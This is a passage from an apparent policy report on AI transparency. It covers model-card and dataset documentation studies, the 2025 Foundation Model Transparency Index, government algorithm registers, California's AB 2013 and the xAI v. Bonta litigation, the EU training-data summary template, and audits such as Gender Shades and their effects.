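Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, read fewer cards but applied a more demanding standard. They drew 43 requirements from 26 AI ethics guidelines and other sources, and checked ten cards against them. Five came from a group that earlier studies had praised, and five belonged to models popular in early 2025. All ten described the quality of the training or testing. Six included a risk assessment, one gave details of an audit, and none explained how the developers had protected the privacy of people in the data.

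Dataset documentation shows a similar pattern. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that the sections on a dataset's uses and purpose were the most complete, and those on how its makers collected and processed the data were the least. A person who wants to know how their photo or medical record got into a dataset would most need the sections on collection and processing.

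As part of the survey by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking an average of 40 minutes each. That time covers only the writing, and a card can include bias results only if someone has tested the model for bias. The researchers then compared the models' downloads with those of 92 similar models. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29 percent, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26 models, the new cards made no visible difference, perhaps because the following weeks included Thanksgiving. This is weak evidence that cards attract users, and it doesn't show that they make developers more accountable.

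### What downstream developers cannot learn

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found model cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, they argue that these cards still fail the developers who build products on other people's models.

Safety information is often too vague to act on. About three-quarters of the 500 models had documentation with at least one safety-related keyword, but only 183 had documentation that mentioned harmful bias or related terms. A keyword search also counts a bare warning that a model "may generate harmful content". A hospital that wants to adapt the model would need to know how the developer tested it, what went wrong, and under what conditions the safeguards failed.

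Many model cards also omit the names of other models used in training. Developers often train a model on text that another model generated, or on another model's ratings of answers. The new model may pick up the older one's faults, and if its card does not name the older model, people who use or build on the new one cannot trace those faults to their source. This matters for accountability because an injured person may need to trace a fault through several companies.

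Only 106 of the 500 models came with an acceptable-use policy, and such a policy may have little legal force. According to Chae and colleagues, widely used open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 grant rights too broad to allow restrictions on use. The developer of a face-recognition model could write "not for law enforcement" on its card, release the model under such a licence, and have no way to stop a police force from using it.

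The amount of safety documentation depended on who made the model and had almost no relation to how often people downloaded it. User demand therefore does not seem to lead developers to write more. Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card, a common template for acceptable-use policies, and licences that make those policies binding. A binding policy would help the original developer act against misuse if it noticed, but would not by itself give the injured person a legal claim.

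### Thirteen companies, one hundred indicators

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies rather than individual cards. It covers foundation models, large general-purpose models that other products build on. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, produced the third edition as follows:

1. They defined 100 indicators, each a piece of information that a company either discloses or does not. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use.
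2. They asked 23 companies to report on their main models. Seven did, and the researchers gathered public information on six others.
3. Two researchers independently scored every indicator for every company. They agreed in 89.4 percent of 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion.
4. They sent the results to the companies, which could correct or add to them. This raised the average score by almost 10 points.

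The 13 companies averaged 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about what goes into a model. Mistral and Midjourney earned none of the 34 points in that area, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each. Some laws now require public summaries of training data, which may raise these scores. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM was the only company to describe its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it, and to give outside parties such as auditors access to it.

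The average in the previous edition, from May 2024, was 58. Much of the fall comes from changes to the index. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. The set of companies also changed, and Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists four newcomers, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without them the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

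Some of the decline is nevertheless real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI adds that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 was significantly late. The share of contacted companies that submitted a report also fell, from 74 percent the year before to 30 percent.

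To test how easy the information was to find, the researchers searched by hand and, separately, with an AI agent for the six companies that sent no report. On average, the agent found additional information on 13 indicators per company and the human team on eight. An injured person who pays a lawyer by the hour will probably miss more than these specialists did in weeks of searching.

Scores of this kind depend heavily on what the scorer values. Mamirov and colleagues also had language models rate the public documentation of 50 AI models, at a total cost of less than three dollars. xAI and Meta scored about 80 percent on their scale, whereas Wan and colleagues gave them 14 and 31 out of 100, respectively. The two studies may have covered different models, but they also weighted the criteria differently. Mamirov and colleagues give 45 percent of the score to safety tests and severe risks,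 such as help with biological weapons. They give 3 percent to tests for unfairness and bias, and 1.5 percent to the developer's name and the release date together. A model could therefore score 95 percent even if its documentation omitted all three.

### Registers of government algorithms

A benefit claimant cannot learn from a model card that an agency has used the model on them. Public registers of government algorithms are meant to fill this gap. The British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, first published in 2021, is a template in which a public body names the team responsible for a tool and any outside supplier, and describes the tool's purpose, data and risks, the part staff play in the decision, and how people can appeal. The Dutch government opened a national register in December 2022, with fields including purpose, legal basis, human involvement and risk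 management.

These fields come closer to what Pepita Ceelie needed to know in Rotterdam than a model card's fields do. They cover who runs the system, what it is for and where to object, but they would not have included her score or the facts that raised it.

The main weakness of both registers has been missing entries. In February 2024 the British government announced that its standard would become mandatory for central departments. In November 2024 the Guardian reported that no department had registered a system since the announcement, and that the register held nine in total, none from the welfare system, the Home Office or the police. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted 33 records in January 2025. In the Netherlands, the national Court of Audit asked government organisations in 2024 which AI systems they had. They reported 433, including some experiments. About 5 percent of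 the 433 were in the public register. Both registers have grown since then.

A missing register entry is harder to detect than a missing model card. Anyone can see that a model on Hugging Face has no card, because the model itself is on the site, but an unregistered government system may leave no public trace. The Dutch percentage could be calculated only because an audit office with its own powers made a separate list.

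### Cards written by language models

Language models might be able to write documentation when developers don't. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) tested a system that fills in a standard template using a model's files and any associated research paper. Of the 48 cards it generated for Hugging Face models, 26 had no factual errors. The other 22 typically had one inaccurate section, usually because a citation did not support the text or because the text was speculative.

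The test was probably easier than ordinary use. The researchers chose popular models whose existing cards had at least 1,000 words, and their system relied most on research papers. Such a system would have little to work from when a model has neither a card nor a paper, which is where help is most needed.

Rearranging existing text is safer. In the same study, a second tool sorted the 48 original cards into the standard template. It misplaced material in only 1.9 percent of sections and lost 4.5 percent of the facts in a typical card. Sorting cards this way could largely solve the problem of 947 section names without adding new claims about the models.

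Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets because they wanted the questions to make creators think about what they were collecting and perhaps change course. Automation would also weaken the documents as evidence. If an engineer states that the company tested a model on older women, a court can ask how they know, but there may be nobody to ask if a language model inferred the statement from a paper.

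### Absent, incomplete and untrue

Documentation can be absent, incomplete or untrue. The surveys and indexes mostly count cards and completed fields, which reveals missing documents and empty fields but not false answers.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaGAI*, a benchmark of 2,541 cases for testing systems that write model and dataset cards, define completeness in a way that makes this clear:

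completeness = fields filled in both the generated card and the reference card / fields filled in the reference card

If the reference card has 20 completed fields and a system fills in 18 of them, three wrongly, its completeness is 90 percent. Leaving those three fields blank would have lowered the figure to 75 percent, so completeness alone rewards guessing. Zhang and colleagues therefore also had language models judge the content, and they found a persistent trade-off between completeness and faithfulness to the source. Human authors have the same incentive to guess when a customer or regulator checks only that every field is filled in.

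Even the datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild has problems that a count of completed fields would miss. The main text gives the number of people as 5,749, but a summary table gives 5,649. The text is right, because 1,680 people have several photos and 4,069 have one. The answer to a question about sensitive data, such as racial origin or biometric data, is that nothing is confidential because all of it came from news stories, which does not address the question.

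A careful reader can catch these mistakes from the document alone. People usually find more serious ones only by comparing the description with the system, as happened with Northpointe's equation for COMPAS and CNAF's list of criteria. A model card for Rotterdam's algorithm could have listed the script for detecting over-represented groups as a safeguard. The card would have been complete but misleading, because the city never used the script.

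Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged this limit when they proposed model cards, writing that a card's accuracy relies on the integrity of its creators. They doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones. They also recommended outside audits and test data that others can use to repeat the developer's measurements. Gebru and colleagues likewise warn that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

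A specific statement, even a false one, can be more useful to an injured person than a blank field because it can be checked. If a developer writes that it tested a model on 5,000 women and found an error rate of 2 percent, a court can ask for the test records and an auditor can try to repeat the result. They have no result to check if the developer writes only that the model "may not perform equally well for all users".

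## Compliance with laws that require training-data disclosure

A court can test a developer's statement about its training data only if the developer has made one, and developers tend to disclose less about their data than about anything else. California and the European Union now require them to publish training-data summaries. California's law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU requirement, which is part of the AI Act, has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and regulators have had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

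Neither law would have helped most of the people described in earlier sections. AB 2013 covers generative AI, which produces text, images, video or audio, and the EU requirement covers general-purpose models. The systems used in Rotterdam, at CNAF and in Broward County produce scores, so their makers would not have had to publish a summary. As late as June 2024, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024) described a bill that covered AI systems in general, but Shen and colleagues report that legislators narrowed it to generative AI after industry groups objected. The EU act sets quality standards for the training data of high-risk systems, but providers have to describe those data to the organisations that use the systems, not to the public.

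### What California requires

California's AB 2013 applies to anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative AI system for public use, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024). It covers systems released since the start of 2022, whether or not users pay. The developer must post documentation of the training data on its own website before each release or substantial update. "Training" includes testing and fine-tuning. The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies.

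An earlier version of the bill required "a description" of the datasets. After companies objected, citing trade secrets and feasibility, the requirement became "a high-level summary" covering at least twelve items. The table compares those items with OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words.

| What the developer must state | OpenAI's answer |
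|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data; no names |
| 2. How the data serve the system's purpose | They help it understand language and the world |
| 3. Number of data points | Trillions of tokens |
| 4. Types of data points | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content |
| 5. Whether any are under copyright, trademark or patent | Some "may be" under copyright; others are in the public domain |
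| 6. Whether it bought or licensed them | It has access to some through partners |
| 7. Whether they include personal information | Some may |
| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information | Some may |
| 9. Any cleaning or processing, and why | "A variety of techniques", to improve performance and accuracy |
| 10. When the data were collected | From about 2018, and still continuing |
| 11. When it first used them | 2021 |
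| 12. Whether it uses synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI addresses every item, but only its last three answers are definite. In its sixth answer, it does not say whether it paid for any of the data. Because one statement covers all its systems, readers cannot tell how the training data differ between models.

The other companies' statements differ mainly in how directly they answer. On copyright, Google says that its datasets may include protected material and that it uses them under licences or as the law allows. On personal information it is a little more direct than OpenAI, saying that some of its datasets do include personal information, aggregate consumer information or both. But Google also covers all its generative services in one brief statement, from advertising to YouTube. Shen and colleagues found Anthropic's document the most detailed of the three. It tries to address every item and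 gives some information on how the company acquires and processes data. xAI published a statement on 30 December 2025, the day after it sued to block the law. On sources, it too names only broad groups such as public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the statements from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is specific enough to protect anyone's personal data or copyright. It is less clear whether the statements break the law, because the statute does not define "high-level" and requires "sources or owners", so a company can argue that a list of broad categories is enough. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (January 2026) suggested that these early statements were beginning to show how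 the market would interpret the law.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in federal court. It made three claims: that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, that it compels speech, and that it is too vague. The company asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped California from enforcing the law against it while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026.

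California first argued that xAI had no right to sue because nobody had threatened it. According to PPC Land (2026), the judge disagreed because xAI had published a limited statement and clearly wanted to say no more, and the state would not rule out taking action against it.

The Takings Clause of the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and trade secrets can count as property. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) says the result depends on whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret when it developed it. That helps xAI, because AB2013 covers models released before the legislature had considered the law. But a company also has to identify the secret it would lose, and the judge found that xAI had argued mostly in hypotheticals. xAI conceded that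 many AI companies' datasets overlap, and it did not allege that its own were unique, unusually large or cleaned in a distinctive way.

California's best answer to this claim is that the law requires very little. Sokhansanj argues that if the state accepts statements as general as OpenAI's, xAI will struggle to show that it would lose anything valuable by complying. xAI says the statement it has already published reveals no trade secrets, so it has to argue that the law requires more. But the more narrowly the state reads the law in court, the less it can later demand from developers.

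**Speech.** The outcome of the second claim depends largely on how strictly a court examines the law:

- Under strict scrutiny, which xAI wants, California would have to show a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it.
- Under an intermediate test for commercial speech, known as *Central Hudson*, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- Under the most lenient test, *Zauderer*, a state can require companies to disclose facts that are uncontroversial, if this is not unduly burdensome.

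The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between products, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. He thought *Zauderer* might apply, but noted that the Supreme Court has rarely used it outside cases about misleading advertising. xAI had argued that California wanted to influence its models' outputs by exposing supposedly biased data. The judge found nothing in the statute to support this, and the language about bias came from a trade union federation that backed the bill.

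*California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), published in The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the order at length. In one passage, the judge imagines a consumer who wants to know whether a developer used certain medical data, in order to judge whether the model is reliable. That is a good reason to have a disclosure law, but OpenAI's statement would not answer the consumer's question. The judge acknowledged that the litigation might show high-level summaries to be of limited use to consumers. He also wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its free-speech claim, though it was not yet likely to win.

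xAI argued that the law is vague because it does not define "dataset" or "data point", and because a company cannot know when it has disclosed enough if the list of disclosures begins "including, but not limited to". The judge replied that xAI used the word "dataset" comfortably throughout its own complaint, and that an incomplete list gives more guidance than no list. He did not decide whether data used to "train" a system differ from data used in its "development", since the statute uses both words.

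xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and Judge Bernal paused his own proceedings. In its written reply, xAI argued that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. That is a difficult question for the state, since almost any fact about a product could help somebody choose. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by 28 November. The law remains in force, and the appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief.

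Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports fears that the ruling could undermine other current and future disclosure rules. Sokhansanj thinks xAI's reasoning, if courts accepted it, could also weaken financial, environmental and safety disclosures. He considers xAI's takings claim less of a threat to California's SB 53, because that law lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish.

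### The European template

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights. Unlike California, the EU prescribes a template, which the Commission issued in July 2025 in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*.

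The form has three parts. The first identifies the provider and the model and gives the amount of each type of data. The second covers sources: public and private datasets, data that automated programs called crawlers collect from websites, user data, synthetic data and anything else. The third covers how the provider respects copyright holders' opt-outs and removes illegal content. PYMNTS reports that providers must list the top 10 percent of crawled domain names by amount of data, or the top 5 percent for small and medium-sized companies.

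OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before that model reached the EU market, shows how a large company fills in the form:

| Field in the template | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Amount of data | Over 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages |
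| Commercial licences from rights holders | Neither yes nor no, but "Other", with a note about partnerships |
| Private datasets from other parties | Yes; none named |
| Crawler | GPTBot |
| Most relevant domain names | Types of site, such as research repositories and government resources |
| User data | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| Synthetic data | Yes, from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models |
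| Removal of illegal content | Automated filters, keyword rules, classifiers and matching against known material |

This is considerably more than OpenAI tells Californians. The disclosure names a dataset, a crawler and three models that produced training data, so a person can trace where at least some of the new model's training data came from. The amounts are less informative than they seem, because the top band has no upper limit and the band below it for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. However, the European form has no field for whether the data include personal information, which California requires developers to state.

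OpenAI also gives different dates in the two documents. In the Californian one, it dates the start of its data collection to about 2018, but in the EU one it says that the crawled data date from March 2013 to May 2026. OpenAI did not exist in 2013, so the earlier date probably refers to pages that someone else had archived. Both answers may be true, but the Californian law requires disclosure of when the data in the datasets were collected, and the EU answer fits that requirement better.

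The most obvious failure is in the field for domain names. A newspaper publisher who wants to know whether OpenAI crawled its site finds a list of types of site instead. Even a complete answer would name only the top 10 percent of domains. If a crawler collected data from 10 million domains, the list would have a million names, and a small blog would probably be among the nine million left out.

### Grading the first summaries

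Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) published the first systematic assessment of training-content summaries, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. In January 2026 they looked for summaries, starting with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI. They checked search engines, model pages, legal pages and technical reports, and found no summary from any of the six companies. Google and OpenAI had told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working out what the rules required.

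Providers that had not published summaries had a partial excuse. They have until August 2027 to publish them for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, and nobody could fine them for missing summaries until August 2026. But the requirement already applied to newer models, and Blankvoort and colleagues note that many major providers had released updated models.

The researchers searched a European index of open-source AI and found four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. To grade them, they split the template into 242 metrics, each a single check. For example, the field for a provider's name and contact details became two metrics. An evaluator scored each metric 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the information was sufficient, and multiplied the score by a weight for the metric's importance. The researchers grouped the results into transparency (whether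 information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and usefulness (whether people can find and understand it).

| Document | Transparency | Usefulness | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% | Some irrelevant text |
| Bielik v3, SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% | Refers readers to outside papers for its public datasets |
| Bria 3.2, Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% | No contact details for the company itself |
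| SmolLM3, Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% | A missing field on synthetic data; hard to save a copy |
| Phi-4, Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% | Whole parts missing, including user data |

(The overall scores do not match the stated method. Apertus's section scores for transparency average 95.2 percent, for example. Averaging the sections keeps the documents in the same order for transparency, but for usefulness it puts Bielik, at about 83 percent, ahead of SmolLM3, at about 70 percent.)

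Phi-4 scored low. When asked one question about its data, Microsoft said that it follows all relevant laws on personal information, which does not answer the question. But Microsoft had not labelled the document as its summary under the AI Act, and no summary was due yet because it released Phi-4 in December 2024. Bria scored high, but the company says it trained only on licensed data, for which the template requires few details.

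Blankvoort and colleagues had no access to the training data, so their grades, like the surveys of model cards, cannot reveal false answers. One of them scored each document and another then checked the result with him, which is less reliable than two people scoring separately. Several small organisations completed the template, which is good evidence that a developer can do so, but the assessment cannot show how hard it would be for a company with far more data and a greater risk of lawsuits.

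### Since August 2026

The European Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The prospect of enforcement probably encouraged some companies to publish summaries of their training data. Around the middle of the year, Maynard still listed Anthropic, Mistral and xAI among the companies that had not. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group, published a new count in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. By then, Anthropic and Mistral had published summaries.

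OpenAI has published several training-data summaries, including one for GPT-5.5 that repeats passages of the GPT-6 Astra summary word for word. It is less clear whether Google, Meta and xAI have now published theirs. xAI declined to sign the transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, but the law requires companies to publish the summary whether or not they sign.

The number of summaries grew, but they did not become more complete. The lab found that no provider named the specific websites it crawled. Anthropic's summary gave no information about the domains it had scraped, although Reddit had sued the company in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments. Mistral did not even identify its crawler, so website owners could not tell when it was collecting their content.

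On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the requests showed that the office expected companies to have checked whether their models fall under the rules, prepared their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code of practice or complied another way. Providers of the most capable models, which the act treats as a systemic risk, had to answer further questions about their duties for those models. It remains unclear whether the office asked about training summaries, and no fine over a summary appears to be public. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. These may matter more than the requests, because employees and suppliers know things about training data that outsiders cannot check.

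### The lesson of food labels

Supporters of data disclosure often compare it to nutrition labels. Shen and colleagues examine the comparison and find that it counts against both laws. They describe a specification gap between a law's purpose and what it requires companies to disclose, an enforcement gap between what it requires and what companies accurately publish, and an impact gap between publication and any change in what people do.

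California's law requires much less than its goals call for. Legislators hoped it would help people make informed purchases, reduce bias, and protect privacy and copyright, but people still cannot ask whether a dataset includes their own work or personal information. The EU's law has a clearer purpose, and its list of domains would serve that purpose for large publishers if companies supplied it. Neither law requires developers to say how much they paid the people who labelled their data.

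The history of food label enforcement is discouraging. In 1994, US regulators tested random samples and found that 48 percent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. They later stopped random testing. From 1998 to 2008, the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Consumers have no federal right to sue over such labels, but competitors do. In 2014, the Supreme Court let the juice maker POM Wonderful sue Coca-Cola over a drink marketed as pomegranate juice.

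Training-data summaries are harder to check than food labels. Anyone can send a carton of juice to a laboratory, but using a model doesn't reveal how much copyrighted text it was trained on. Competitors are also unlikely to help check a summary if they rely on similar data. Testing a company's account usually takes a lawsuit. In September 2026, a federal judge in a copyright case doubted Meta's claim to have identified all the magazines it used for training, according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*. Meta had listed nine issues over 17 years. The judge could press the company for more because the court had power over it and the plaintiffs had a reason to look.

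California's AB 2013 names no enforcement agency and provides no standard disclosure form. The state would probably have to rely on its general law against unfair competition, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The total could be large if a court counted every affected user as a separate violation. Popular AI reports that California's justice department has requested money to monitor compliance, so the state may intend to enforce the law. A private person would have to show a financial loss caused by the missing disclosure, and could not collect penalties. An artist would usually do better to sue over copyright. The EU has a designated enforcer, a standard form and much larger fines, though individuals have no explicit right to sue under the AI Act.

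The impact gap concerns what companies and customers do with a summary. After American law required food makers to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because overstating is less risky than leaving it out. Similarly, a developer that says all its data "may include personal information" will never be caught in a false denial, but the reader learns nothing. Customers who object have few alternatives, because most large models are trained on as much of the web as their developers can collect.

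Shen and colleagues recommend writing disclosures for intermediaries such as journalists, researchers and non-profits, who can turn them into something the public can use. The AI Accountability Lab already does this with its grades. In January, Blankvoort and colleagues assessed labelled summaries from four providers. When they wrote their paper, only the team behind Apertus had responded. It confirmed the problems and promised to take them into account next time. This effect is small and concerns the summary rather than the choice of training data.

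### The case for even a coarse summary

Several groups have filed briefs asking the Ninth Circuit to uphold California's law. According to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026), a group of AI researchers and policy organisations argued that undisclosed training data can contain personal information, illegal material and test questions that make a model look better than it is. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large companies control what the public can learn about their systems, and that disclosure laws can break that monopoly. Supporters of another brief argue in Tech Policy Press that a business that buys an AI hiring tool may face a discrimination suit over it, and cannot judge that risk if it knows nothing about how the developer trained the tool.

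These arguments are strongest where a summary contains something outsiders can compare with their own records. OpenAI names GPTBot and says it is designed to obey a site's robots.txt file, which tells crawlers what they may collect. A website owner can block GPTBot, check the server's logs for its visits, and complain to the AI Office if it ignored the block. OpenAI also names Common Crawl, whose archive is public, so the owner can look for their pages there. That search would be much more informative if OpenAI had said which editions of the archive it used, as the AI Accountability Lab would like.

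A summary can also save a regulator time. OpenAI has said that it used synthetic data and private datasets, so the AI Office can ask which ones without first having to prove that it used any. A named dataset and a collection period can help an illustrator judge whether a lawsuit is worth the cost. Private individuals benefit least from either law. They have no server logs, and someone whose medical records ended up on a web page they have never seen would not know which website to look for, even if a company listed every domain it crawled.

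## What changed after audits and disclosures

Training-data summaries are too new for anyone to know whether they will change what developers do. Some audits have a longer record. Researchers repeated one of them a year later to see whether the companies had fixed the problem.

### Gender Shades and its follow-up

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a face as male or female. They had only black-box access. Existing test sets contained few darker-skinned women, so the researchers collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries.

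The three products labelled 88 to 94 percent of all faces correctly, a figure a company might have used to show its product was ready for sale. But *Gender Shades* showed that every product did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 20.8 to 34.7 percent. For lighter-skinned men, no product's error rate was above 0.8 percent.

The auditors sent their results to the companies in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. They followed a practice from computer security, in which researchers give a company time to fix a flaw before they announce it. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the original audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows the error rates:

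| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | All faces, 2017 | All faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 6.3% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 12.1% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 8.7% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 6.6% |

The test set includes about 270 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's errors on this group fell from about 56 to four, a drop too large to be due to chance.

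The audit probably contributed to the fall in error rates. IBM released a new version in 66 days, and Microsoft and Face++ took about six months. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their updates. Error rates also fell most for the group the auditors had singled out.

The comparison is still not a controlled experiment. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so nobody knows whether they improved too. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50 percent then, it would have fallen about as far as Microsoft's, even though the auditors had not named Amazon. The researchers also didn't choose the companies at random. They added Kairos because it had responded publicly to the original audit, which makes it a poor example of a company unaffected by the audit. A controlled experiment would need many companies, and the auditors would have to choose at random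 which ones to name.

The published study also gave enough detail for a company to rebuild the test set, so some of the improvement might not carry over to other faces.

The follow-up audit also gave the public a figure to compare with IBM's own. IBM had run its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, while the researchers measured 17.0 percent. IBM had counted only the answers to which its software assigned a confidence above 99 percent.

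The repair was narrow, because labelling a face as male or female is a different task from checking whether two photos show the same person, which is closer to what police do. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on that second task. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. IBM's attempt at repair also caused a new problem, because it sought more varied training data by building a dataset from photos on Flickr, whose users had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

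In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until Congress passed a law. By then shareholders and senators had cited Gender Shades in letters. But the companies acted during mass protests against racism, so it is hard to tell how much the audit contributed.

### How organisations come to abandon an algorithm

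Some critics want an organisation to stop using an algorithm altogether, because a more accurate version would do the same harm more efficiently. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 campaigns of this kind, 16 of them outside the United States. In 24 cases, an organisation had abandoned the algorithm in at least one place. From news reports, court papers and other public material, the researchers pieced together a timeline for each case and identified six phases. They can overlap or repeat, and some cases skip one:

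1. **Discovery.** People learn that the algorithm exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for more than a year before a report made it public.
2. **Diagnosis.** Critics collect evidence. In Missouri, home care nurses filled in assessments for 1,200 patients so that legal aid groups and researchers could estimate how a proposed algorithm would change their care.
3. **Dissemination.** Critics take the evidence to the press, social media or the street.
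4. **Dialogue.** The owner answers, often with a denial. After a user of an eating disorder charity's chatbot posted its harmful advice, an executive accused her of lying and later retracted the comment.
5. **Decision.** The owner repairs the algorithm, keeps it or drops it, or a court or legislature forces the issue.
6. **Death.** The owner stops using the algorithm, and people whom it harmed may seek redress.

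Disclosure mattered most before an algorithm was used. Owners who announced their plans at that stage sometimes dropped the algorithm before it could hurt anyone. In Pittsburgh, students used a public records request to show that the city had not meaningfully consulted the neighbourhoods it was policing.

Source code played a smaller part in these changes. Johnson and colleagues divide critics' evidence into tests of an algorithm's outputs and investigations of the human decisions behind it. Most of their examples rely on test results, records or the experiences of affected people, and none of the main ones depends on outsiders reading source code.

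Most owners who abandoned an algorithm did so by choice, often after publicity. Oregon's human services department had spent four years on a pilot that predicted child maltreatment, and decided to stop it two weeks after a critical story by the Associated Press. Lawsuits took years and cost much more. Lawyers for people in Idaho whose home care an algorithm had cut put in 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts. But litigation also worked against owners who ignored criticism, and it sometimes won something for the people affected:

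| Algorithm | What ended its use | What people already affected received |
|---|---|---|
| Home care hours, Arkansas | A state court ruling | $460,000 for three plaintiffs, nothing for hundreds of others |
| Home care budgets, Idaho | A lawsuit | Their original budgets, under a settlement |
| Exam grades, United Kingdom | Protests by students | New grades based on their teachers' assessments |
| Child welfare screening, Oregon | The department's decision, after press coverage | Nothing; officials did not reopen closed investigations |

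Redress of any kind was rare. Organisations that abandoned an algorithm already in use usually left its past decisions in place. One exception was the Dutch government, which paid €30,000 to each family it had falsely accused of benefits fraud. Suppliers usually faced no penalty. The state of Arkansas paid the whole settlement over an algorithm developed by interRAI. The Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, but its maker renamed itself Geolitica and kept selling to other cities. Another police technology company later acquired some of its intellectual property.

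These cases can't show how often campaigns succeed, because the researchers chose well-documented ones and so left out any that nobody reported. The study is also better evidence of how abandonment happens than of what causes it. The researchers found that visible criticism made a response more likely, but they based this on comparing timelines and did not use a statistical test. Journalists may also prefer stories about algorithms that are already in trouble.

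### Few tools for the last steps

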